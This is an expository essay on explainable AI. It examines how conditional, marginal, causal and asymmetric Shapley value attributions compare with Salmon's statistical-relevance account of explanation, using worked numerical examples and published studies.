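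The SR model has the same fault, and the theatre company example shows how serious it can be. Suppose that one meal in ten is spoiled, with the other figures as before, and that a model uses the state of the meal and whether the company cancelled to estimate the probability that both actors are ill. This probability is 0.06 on average and 0.97 after a spoiled meal and a cancellation. Of the 0.91 difference, conditional Shapley values attribute 0.47 to the meal and 0.44 to the cancellation. This is a reasonable account of the estimate, because the model does use the cancellation, and marginal values also divide the credit almost equally. But it is absurd as an account of the illness, for the reason that troubled Salmon in 1971.

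If nobody has measured the air pressure, a model has to forecast from barometers alone. When two barometers both read low, the forecast is about 0.79, and each barometer gets half of the excess over 0.50. Nobody could tell from these figures that a feature is missing, because Shapley's efficiency axiom makes the shares add up to the whole difference whichever features we have recorded. This explanation of the storm still fails Salmon's requirement that cells be homogeneous in fact, even if nobody can yet know that it does.

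Measuring the common cause does not always put things right. Take the drug that raises every patient's chance of recovery by ten percentage points, and that doctors give to 70 per cent of frail patients and 30 per cent of robust ones. If we record only the drug, a treated patient has a predicted recovery of 0.62 against an average of 0.65, so the drug gets −0.03. Now suppose that we record frailty too. Salmon's partition has four cells, with recovery rates of 90, 80, 50 and 40 per cent, and the drug's benefit is plain in both groups. For a frail patient who took it, the conditional values come from these averages:

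| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Took the drug | 0.62 |
| Frail | 0.47 |
| Frail and took the drug | 0.50 |

Learning about the drug lowers the estimate by 0.03 if the drug comes first, because it suggests that the patient is frail, and raises the estimate by 0.03 if the drug comes second. The drug's conditional value is therefore exactly 0, even though the model uses the drug and the drug works. Its marginal value is 0.05.

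### Suppressor variables

A feature can also improve predictions without being associated with the outcome. Barometers read lower on hills because there is less air above them, so forecasters have to correct for altitude. Suppose an assistant tosses a coin each day to decide whether to read the barometer in a valley or on a hill. Low regional pressure and the hill each lower the reading by one step.

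| Place | Regional pressure | Reading | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | Not low | High | 0.20 |
| Valley | Low | Middle | 0.80 |
| Hill | Not low | Middle | 0.20 |
| Hill | Low | Low | 0.80 |

The place has no effect on the weather, and storms follow on half of all days in either place. But a model that forecasts from the barometer reading also needs the place to interpret a middle reading. On a day with a middle reading in the valley, the forecast is 0.80, whereas either the place or the reading alone would leave the estimate at 0.50. Each therefore gets a conditional Shapley value of 0.15, so the place, which was decided by the assistant's coin, gets as much credit for the storm forecast as the barometer reading.

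Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it lets a model suppress noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct for that variation. They argue that an attribution method should give importance only to features associated with the target (the outcome that the model predicts), and they call this the statistical association property. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already called for such a requirement.

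Conditional Shapley values lack this property. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived exact values for a linear model with one informative feature, x₁, and one suppressor, x₂. If w₂ is the weight that the model puts on the suppressor, their result for it simplifies to

φ₂ = ½ × w₂ × (x₂ − E[X₂ | x₁]).

The suppressor adds nothing when we learn it first. When we learn it second, it adds its weight times the difference between its actual value and the value we expected from x₁. The same formula applies to the hill example. A low reading can occur only on the hill, so after a low reading we already know the place, and the place gets no credit.

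A reader could also mistake the attribution for medical advice. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In the simulation, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, which raises glucose by 40 units, and each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. Breakfast has no effect on who has the disease. For a patient with a glucose of 130, the simulation's equations give a probability of diabetes of about 0.18 if we know only the glucose. The probability rises to 0.99 if the patient ate 20 grams of carbohydrate and falls almost to 0 if the patient ate 100 grams. The small breakfast therefore gets a value of about +0.41 and the large one about −0.09, so a big breakfast seems to protect people from diabetes. In a second simulation, a high body mass index got a negative value for diabetes although it made the disease more likely.

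Salmon's partition counts suppressors as relevant too. By Shalizi's test, the place where the assistant reads the barometer matters, because moving a middle reading from the valley to the hill takes it from one cell to the other. Salmon has a defence that is not available for Shapley values. The partition has only two cells: the days when the regional pressure was low and the days when it was not. The reading and the place help us work out which cell a day belongs to, but we can then explain the storm by the low pressure and mention neither. An attribution has to assign a number to each input. Even if we add the regional pressure as a third feature and the forecast uses only that, the reading and the place still get 0.05 each.

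Requiring important features to be associated with the target excludes the place and the breakfast, but not the barometer or the cancelled play, which are associated with the outcomes they fail to explain. Haufe and colleagues accept this, because they propose the requirement only as a necessary condition. Even that is hard to defend, because, as Martin and Haufe argue, looking at features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. Their example, the product of two coin tosses scored 0 or 1, does not show this, because a 1 on either coin doubles the expected product. A working example is a staircase light that is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions. If people leave each switch up half the time, independently of the other, neither switch alone is associated with the light being on, though together they control it. When the light is on, each switch gets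 a conditional Shapley value of 0.25.

Suppose a spy sends a one-bit message, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and encrypts it by swapping 0 and 1 whenever a random key is 1. A model predicts the message from the encrypted bit and the key. The message is 1 exactly when the encrypted bit and the key differ, so the frequencies are the same as for the light and the two switches. When the message is 1, the encrypted bit and the key each have a conditional Shapley value of 0.25. Flipping a switch changes the light, but changing the key does not change the message. Conditional Shapley values and Salmon's partition cannot distinguish the switch from the key, and the association property excludes both of these inputs.

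| Factor | Does it influence the outcome? | Does Salmon's partition depend on it? | Conditional Shapley value | Is it associated with the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random spell on salt | No | No | 0 | No |
| Barometer, with pressure recorded | No | No | 0.12 | Yes |
| Cancelled play | No | Yes | 0.44 | Yes |
| Place of the reading | No | Yes | 0.15 | No |
| Encryption key | No | Yes | 0.25 | No |
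| Staircase switch | Yes | Yes | 0.25 | No |

Martin and Haufe conclude that no method based only on observed data can be expected to remove this kind of error. The examples of the light and the message support this conclusion, because a method that uses only the frequencies must treat the two cases alike.

### Proxies and redlining

Defenders of conditional values think an unused feature sometimes deserves credit. In redlining, American lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, and because the neighbourhoods were segregated, this excluded Black applicants without any mention of race. Kumar and colleagues attribute to Adler and colleagues the view that we should measure a feature's information by how well the remaining features predict it. On this view, a model that uses neighbourhood also uses information about race, even if race is not an input.

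We can turn the storm forecast into such a case by renaming its variables. A lender's model approves applicants with probability 0.80 if they live in the first of two neighbourhoods and 0.20 if they live in the second. Half of the applicants live in each, and 90 per cent of those in the first are white, compared with 10 per cent in the second. The model does not use race, so the marginal value of race is 0 for everyone. Yet the average probability of approval is 0.74 for white applicants and 0.26 for Black applicants. The conditional value of race is 0.12 for a white applicant from the first neighbourhood and −0.12 for a Black applicant from the second. An auditor who saw only the marginal values might clear the lender of racial discrimination.

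This is a strong argument for using conditional expectations, but a weaker one for averaging them with Shapley's formula. The auditor's evidence is the gap between 0.74 and 0.26, which is available before any averaging. White applicants' approval exceeds the average by 0.24, and the Shapley value is smaller, at 0.12, only because we already know the neighbourhood in half the orders. Chen and colleagues recommend conditional values for finding hidden bias, but they also mention that ordinary correlation analysis could identify the proxies.

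The averaging can also make a model that corrects for discrimination look discriminatory. Haufe and colleagues observe that a hiring model may use a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from other features. Suppose a biased test marks one group of candidates down by one step, and the model adds the step back. Group membership then has the same role as the hill. The gap between the groups' average predictions is 0, but a candidate's group can still get a conditional value of 0.15. The auditor would see credit for the protected attribute in both this model and the discriminating one.

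### Impossible inputs

The other main defence is that conditional values, unlike marginal ones, never depend on a model's output for impossible cases such as the child with a driving licence. According to Kumar and colleagues, Aas's group and Frye's group developed ways to estimate conditional values partly to stay within realistic data. Salmon's model shares this advantage because its probabilities are frequencies among actual cases.

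If the barometer never errs, a computer that forecasts storms from the pressure and one that forecasts them from the barometer reading will always agree. Marginal Shapley values give all the credit to the pressure in the first computer and all of it to the reading in the second. This difference depends entirely on what the computers would forecast if the pressure and the reading disagreed. Conditional Shapley values give each input half the credit in both computers.

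Whether that is an advantage depends on whether someone might intervene. Somebody who only wants forecasts under normal conditions has no reason to prefer either computer. But if someone pushes the needle down on a fine day, this produces a combination that was absent from the data, and only the second computer will forecast a storm. Interventions often create combinations that nobody has observed, because they cut a variable off from its usual causes. So conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but they also give no information about some of the inputs that an intervention would produce.

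Kumar and colleagues called the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values a catch-22 and judged Shapley values unsuitable as a general measure of importance. Chen and colleagues answered that each version is right for some purpose, describing marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". They ran an experiment for each version.

### Loans and leukaemia genes

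The first experiment by Chen and colleagues concerned people who want to know how to get a loan. Using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value. Following each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of default (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment). The predicted risk fell far more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

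This result was almost inevitable. In a linear model, the marginal value of a feature is β(x − μ), where β is its coefficient, x its value and μ its average. The output falls by exactly this amount when we replace x with μ. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so if the attributions are for the log odds, the marginal ranking starts with the replacement that lowers the log odds most. Chen and colleagues give much the same reason for their result. The experiment confirms that crediting features the model doesn't use misleads anyone who wants to change the output. It doesn't test whether the applicants would have become more likely to repay, and Haufe and colleagues warn against assuming that a change that improves a prediction also improves the outcome.

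For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus random noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. Up to each position, the ranking by conditional values included more of the 40 genes than the ranking by marginal values, and both included more than a random order.

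Conditional values have an advantage here because Lasso tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. If it keeps the wrong one, marginal values give the true cause no credit, while conditional values give it some. But conditional values also give credit to correlated genes that have no effect. The method works for deciding which genes to test next, which is how Chen and colleagues present it. The simulation also excludes the hardest cases, since no gene responds to the outcome and all 40 causes are among the 1,000 measured genes. A real cancer could change the activity of many genes, and these would then be related to its effects on patients as the cancelled play is to the illness.

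Chen and colleagues also tried Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. Marginal values for an Elastic Net model were about as good for finding the genes as conditional values for Lasso. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

### Information without causes

All these defences treat attributions as information about a prediction or as clues to investigate further. Räz similarly defends statistical relevance itself, using a "sub-causal" version of Salmon's model that he applied to deep neural networks. If a network learns to keep only the distinctions in its input that help it predict the outcome, we can find out which ones it keeps without knowing what causes what. The objection that a partition cannot tell a symptom from a cause then no longer applies, because the explanation isn't meant to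 identify causes.

Räz defends Salmon's partition, and only part of his defence carries over to Shapley values. The partition doesn't depend on the barometer reading if the input includes the pressure, and it doesn't change when a column is duplicated. Conditional Shapley values lack both properties, neither of which concerns causation.

Most of Salmon's objections disappear if we read a conditional Shapley value only as a measure of how much information a feature gives about the model's output, and not as a reason why the outcome occurred. A low barometer reading is evidence about the forecast, and a cancelled play is evidence about the actors' health. Salmon's equation for relevance shows that effects give information about their causes just as causes do about their effects, so insensitivity to direction is no longer a fault. Leaving a cause unmeasured doesn't affect whether the measure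 is accurate. Someone who already has the barometer reading can still learn something from where the assistant took it.

The faults that remain come from the averaging. The barometer's 0.12 is correct neither for a person who knows the pressure nor for one who doesn't. Learning about the drug changes the estimate for the frail patient at both steps, but the changes average to 0, which looks like no information. The clerk's copy lowers the pressure's share although everybody's information stays the same. Publishing the conditional expectations without the average would avoid these faults. There are only four expectations with two features, but more than a million with twenty, and people use Shapley values because they cannot read a list that long. They could instead choose the few comparisons that match what they already know. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that an average of all possible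 comparisons is a sensible summary. They cite Tim Miller's review of social science research, which concluded that people select the contrasts that matter when they explain things to one another.

The informational reading also depends on users keeping to it. Kumar and colleagues describe a study by other researchers, who observed and surveyed data scientists using the SHAP software. Many of the data scientists misunderstood what the values meant but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready to use.

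## Whether causal versions of the Shapley value avoid the defects

Because many users read attributions as causes, some researchers have tried to produce attributions that really are causal. They still average over orders of the features, as Shapley did over orders of players, but change either how they fill in the unknown features or which orders they count.

### Setting a program's inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that marginal Shapley values are already causal. They distinguished a feature of the world, such as the air pressure over a town, from the number someone enters into a forecasting model. Normally the pressure determines the number, but we can enter any number, and this changes the forecast without changing the weather. In their causal graph, arrows run from each real feature to its own input and from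 every input to the output, but not between inputs.

Suppose we set the inputs in S to the values x_S. This cuts them off from the real features, which were their only link to the other inputs. The other inputs keep the joint distribution they had before, so

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. To derive it, Janzing and colleagues needed to know only that a program's inputs cause its output, not how pressure and barometers affect each other.

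Lundberg and Lee treated marginal values as an approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues thought the marginal values were the correct attributions, so researchers who approximated the conditional values more closely were making matters worse. They also compared the two on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion recordings, and found much smaller errors for the marginal values. But they had defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. For a linear model that is exactly the marginal value, so the comparison was almost certain to favor marginal values.

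The derivation is convincing as an answer to why the computer forecast a storm. Critics object to its premise that we may vary the inputs independently of one another. Varying them this way can require outputs for cases that never occur, as in the example of the barometer that an assistant reads either in a valley or on a hill. The reading is never low in the valley, but to calculate the marginal value of "valley" we need the model's forecast for a low reading there. We can't learn from weather records what that forecast should be. On a day with a middle reading in the valley, the marginal value of "valley" is 0.125 if the model would forecast 0 for a low reading there, and 0.25 if it would forecast 1.

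### Setting features in the world

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, had a different objection. Marginal values credit a feature only for its direct effect on the model, so they ignore a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts through other features. Heskes and colleagues therefore declined to separate a model's inputs from the features of the world. Their value function is

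v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where the intervention now takes place in a causal graph of the world. If we set the season to winter, the temperature falls, and a model that uses only temperature changes its output. Part of the credit then goes to the season as an indirect effect.

To demonstrate the method, they trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date, the season and the weather, and assumed that the season affects the weather but not the reverse. They then compared two days in 2012 when the temperature was about 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October and 6,241 for 3 December. The marginal values for the two predictions were nearly the same, with most of the credit going to temperature. The causal values also gave credit to the season, so they could reflect that 13 degrees is mild for December.

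Few people would dispute the assumption that season affects weather, and the causal explanation is more natural. But nobody knows the correct attribution for a day's rentals, so the demonstration shows only that the method does what its designers intended. Heskes and colleagues called for studies of whether such explanations meet users' needs.

### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, kept the conditional value function but counted only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, rather than giving all orders equal weight. This gives up Shapley's symmetry axiom but keeps the other three. They thought symmetry was often undesirable. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information, but we may want to credit only the cause.

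"Asymmetric Shapley values" first applies the method to census data, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It places age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status, and averages the attributions over many people to divide up the model's accuracy. Sex has a fairly small share under the ordinary conditional values but the largest under the asymmetric ones, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. However, the method still conditions on observed features instead of intervening to set them, so whatever comes first gets credit for everything correlated with it. This matters little for sex, which is close to random at birth, but native country is correlated with parents' wealth and schooling, and some of its credit may belong to them.

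In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues reversed the order, putting department before gender, so that gender received credit only for what it added once the department was known. They used two simulated sets of college admissions in which men got in more often than women. In the first set, this happened only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. Gender got almost nothing in the first set and a clearly positive value in the second. The test worked only because the researchers had already decided that choice of department was an acceptable reason for the difference. Cartwright's roller-skating example showed that such a decision can't be made from the data alone.

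The third experiment was a stricter test, because its result could have contradicted the attributions. The model detected epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 time steps. Asymmetric values, which took the steps in order, fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Frye and colleagues then trained separate models on progressively longer initial segments of the recordings. Their accuracy closely matched the running total of the asymmetric values. This confirms that the values measure how much each step adds to prediction. It is no evidence that the early steps are causes, since a seizure that lasts a minute affects every part of a one-second recording.

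### One forecast, three graphs

The computer in the earlier example forecasts storms from the air pressure and ignores the barometer. When the pressure and the barometer reading are both low, its forecast is 0.30 above average. The table gives the barometer's share of this 0.30 under three causal structures, all with the same joint distribution of pressure and reading. The pressure gets the rest.

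| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure drives the reading | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| An unmeasured factor drives both | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| The reading drives the pressure | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

If the pressure causes the reading, pushing the needle down leaves the pressure low on half of all days, so the average forecast stays at 0.50. The barometer adds nothing in either order, so its causal value is 0. Its value is also 0 if an unmeasured factor causes both. If the reading caused the pressure, setting the reading low would make the pressure low 90 per cent of the time and raise the average forecast to 0.74. The barometer would then add 0.24 when it came first and nothing when it came second, so its causal value would be the average, 0.12.

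The asymmetric values match the causal ones in the first row. In the second row, neither feature causes the other, so both orders count and the barometer gets its conditional value. Heskes and colleagues regarded this as a mistake, since intervening on the barometer would not change the pressure. In the third row, where the reading is a real cause, asymmetric values give it its full effect of 0.24, while causal values halve that effect because we have already set the pressure in half of the orders. Heskes and colleagues allowed that people may prefer to credit the root cause when events follow one another in time.

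Causal Shapley values handle the barometer correctly, as Salmon's screening-off rule did. They also assign zero to the clerk's duplicate column, because changing a copy of the reading changes nothing else. But both results require information that isn't in the data. The three rows have identical frequencies, so someone has to specify which one describes the world.

Heskes and colleagues let users supply less than a complete causal graph. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and says whether the features within each group are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence one another. If the user puts all the features in one group and attributes every correlation to common causes, causal values become marginal values. If the user instead says that all the features in that group influence one another, they become conditional values. Rozenfeld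 similarly argued that when nobody states the causal structure, an implicit assumption takes its place. A user who reads marginal or conditional values as an account of causes in the world has therefore assumed a causal graph, usually without noticing.

Frye and colleagues warned that incorrect causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and advised users to have an expert check that information. In our example, reversing the arrow in the causal graph would raise the barometer's asymmetric value from 0 to 0.24.

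### Keeping to realistic cases

Even with the right graph, an intervention can produce unrealistic cases. Taufiq and colleagues therefore intervened and then discarded them:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z],

where Z is a region that contains most of the data. They proved that changes to the model outside Z have no effect on the resulting values. Among value functions with this protection that average the model's output over some distribution, theirs uses the distribution closest to that of the intervention.

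The researchers tested the method on models that relied entirely on race for realistic inputs but hid this by using two irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. The data came from 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and from a survey of crime in American communities. With marginal values, one of the irrelevant columns was the top feature more often than race. The same happened with conditional values, because the researchers had made those columns correlate with race. With the restricted values, race was the top feature in most cases and neither irrelevant column ever was.

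However, the restricted values can again give credit to a feature the model does not use. Taufiq and colleagues ran a simulation with two correlated features and a model that depended on only one of them. The unused feature received the larger share in more than 30 per cent of cases with conditional values, 4 per cent with restricted values and none with marginal values. They described this as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy.

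The trade-off can be much worse for our barometer. The smallest region containing 90 per cent of days consists of the days when pressure and reading agree. If we set the reading to low and discard every day outside this region, only low-pressure days remain, and the average forecast rises to 0.80. The barometer then gets 0.15, which is half the credit and more than its conditional value of 0.12. If we enlarge the region to cover 95 per cent of days, it must include some of the days when the two disagree. If it includes all of them, the barometer gets 0.

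Taufiq and colleagues defended such credit by arguing that, inside the region, nobody can distinguish a program that uses the pressure from one that uses the reading. This defence fails if someone might push the needle down, as does the same defence of conditional values.

### Salmon's other examples

The barometer is the easiest case for a causal method. The next table gives the values for the other troublesome factors, computed with the true causal graph in each case. The predicted outcome is not a feature.

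| Factor | Conditional | Marginal | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's birth control pills | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Cancelled play | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Place of a middle reading (valley) | 0.15 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Effective drug, frail patient | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Barometer, pressure not recorded | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Causal values improve on conditional ones for the drug. Giving everybody the drug raises the average prediction from 0.65 to 0.70, and giving it to all frail patients raises their average from 0.47 to 0.50. Both steps are now positive, so they no longer cancel. The drug is credited with less than its full effect of 0.10 because the attribution compares the patient with a population in which many people already take it.

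The play's cancellation still gets 0.21 in an explanation of why the model predicts that both actors are ill. Causal Shapley values use a graph of the features, but they divide the model's output, which depends on the cancellation. Taufiq and colleagues described Heskes and colleagues as estimating contributions to the true outcome. Dividing the model's output does that only if the output matches the outcome we would find by actually setting all the features. The two differ when a feature is an effect of the outcome or shares an unmeasured cause with it.

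We could repair the theatre example by replacing the model's output with the outcome itself. If the company cancels regardless of the actors' health, the probability that both are ill is still 0.06 on average and 0.60 after a spoiled meal, so the meal gets 0.54 and the cancellation gets 0. The same method gives 0 to the place of the reading and to the lone barometer. But these attributions explain the illness and the storm, and they no longer add up to the forecast. To calculate them, we also need to know how the features affect the outcome, which is often what we hoped to learn from the attribution.

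In the last row, no choice of graph can help, because the efficiency axiom gives a model's only feature all the credit.

### Connections that make no difference

Salmon's later account had trouble with the chalk on a cue ball, which travels along a causal process without affecting where the other ball goes. An input to a computation can be irrelevant in the same way. Suppose the forecasting program adds the barometer reading to a running total and later subtracts it. An explanation that listed every input with a path to the output would include the reading, even though changing it would never change the forecast.

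Marginal values don't have this defect, because they depend only on what the program would output for different inputs. Causal values don't have it either, as long as the reading has no effect on the pressure. In this respect, both are closer to interventionism than to Salmon's theory of causal processes.

Asymmetric values are more vulnerable, because their ordering depends on whether a causal connection exists, regardless of how strong it is. Heskes and colleagues showed this with the same logical function as the staircase light, where each switch gets 0.25 when the light is on. Suppose we add an arrow from the first switch to the second, even though the first has no influence on the second. The frequencies and the causal values stay the same. The asymmetric values change to 0 for the first switch and 0.5 for the second, because the first switch must now come first in the order and its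 position alone gives no information about the light.

A very weak influence has almost the same effect as an arrow with no influence, which a defender could reasonably refuse to draw. Heskes and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated data and varied the strength of the connection. As the influence disappeared, the causal values approached the symmetrical answer, while the asymmetric values did not.

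None of these methods solves the related problem of Jones's birth control pills, which make no difference to whether a man becomes pregnant. In the example, sex and pill-taking are independent and neither causes the other, so using a causal graph doesn't change the attributions.

### When irrelevant features score highest

Since 2023 Joao Marques-Silva and several colleagues have used cases like this to criticize Shapley values in general. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proposed minimal tests, such as whether an irrelevant feature ever gets a larger score than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that for any number of features from four upwards, some function with yes-or-no inputs and outputs fails that test in at least one case. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

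Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, gave an example with only two features. With one choice of numbers, the model is:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We want to explain the output of 1 when both features are 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1, so the second feature seems irrelevant. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely. The average output is 0.75, which rises to 1 if we learn only that the first feature is 1, and to 1.25 if we learn only that the second is 1. The first feature therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second, for an average of 0. The second feature adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so it averages 0.25 and gets all the credit.

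The two features are independent, so marginal and conditional values agree. If neither feature influences the other, causal values are the same as well.

Marques-Silva and colleagues define relevance using sets of features that guarantee the output. A set is sufficient if every possible case with the same values for those features has the same output as the case we are explaining, or one close enough to it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if we removed any member. In the example, the only such set contains just the first feature. For Jones it contains just his sex, since the model gives every man a probability of 0. The pills are therefore irrelevant, as Salmon wanted. The definition resembles his rule of choosing the broadest homogeneous class, because a sufficient set picks out a class in which the output never varies,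 and removing unnecessary features makes that class as broad as possible.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the second feature isn't a dummy, because it changes the output whenever the first feature is 0. On this view, the score explains why the output differs from the average over all cases, including those in which the second feature matters. This is a fair justification of the second feature's score of 0.25, but a weaker one of the first feature's score of 0, which comes from two effects that cancel, as they did for the drug.

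Marques-Silva and colleagues considered another objection, that their earlier examples were artificial because they treated categories as numbers. They answered with a model whose inputs and outputs vary continuously. Near the case they explain, the output equals the first feature. Yet if we compute the scores with all inputs in the model's range equally likely, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 0.5.

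Their diagnosis changed over time. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", and suggested that the average includes sets of features that should not count. By 2025 the critics blamed only the value function and kept Shapley's formula. They proposed

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

A feature now gets credit only in orders where the output becomes guaranteed when that feature is added. Irrelevant features always get 0. In the two-feature example, the first feature gets 1, and Jones's sex gets all the credit for his prediction. In 1954, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used a similar rule to measure voting power by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

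The critics then compared their scores with those from the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, and found essentially no correlation between the two rankings of the most important features. The choice of value function therefore matters in practice, but the comparison doesn't show which ranking is better, because the new scores are correct by definition if relevance means membership of a minimal sufficient set. Marques-Silva has continued the criticism in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), and told a conference in July 2026 that rigorous explanation with SHAP was "a myth".

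The new value function is all or nothing, so a tiny influence can count as much as a large one. Suppose the forecasting program added 0.001 to the forecast whenever the barometer read low. The pressure alone would no longer guarantee the exact forecast, and the pressure and the barometer would each get 1/2. If we treated forecasts within 0.01 of each other as the same, the pressure would get 1 and the barometer 0, but the user has to choose this tolerance.

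The proposal also explains the model rather than the world. If the meal was spoiled and the play was cancelled, the model estimates that both actors are probably ill. Neither fact alone guarantees that estimate, so the cancellation gets 1/2. If the play goes ahead, the estimate is 0 whatever the actors ate, so the performance gets all the credit for their not both being ill.

Checking every possible case is impractical for large models, so Marques-Silva and colleagues check only a sample. The sample can be the original dataset, in which case correlations matter again. If the barometer never errs, every recorded day with a low reading has the same forecast, just as every day with low pressure does. Each feature is sufficient by itself in the sample, so each gets 1/2, although the program ignores the barometer.
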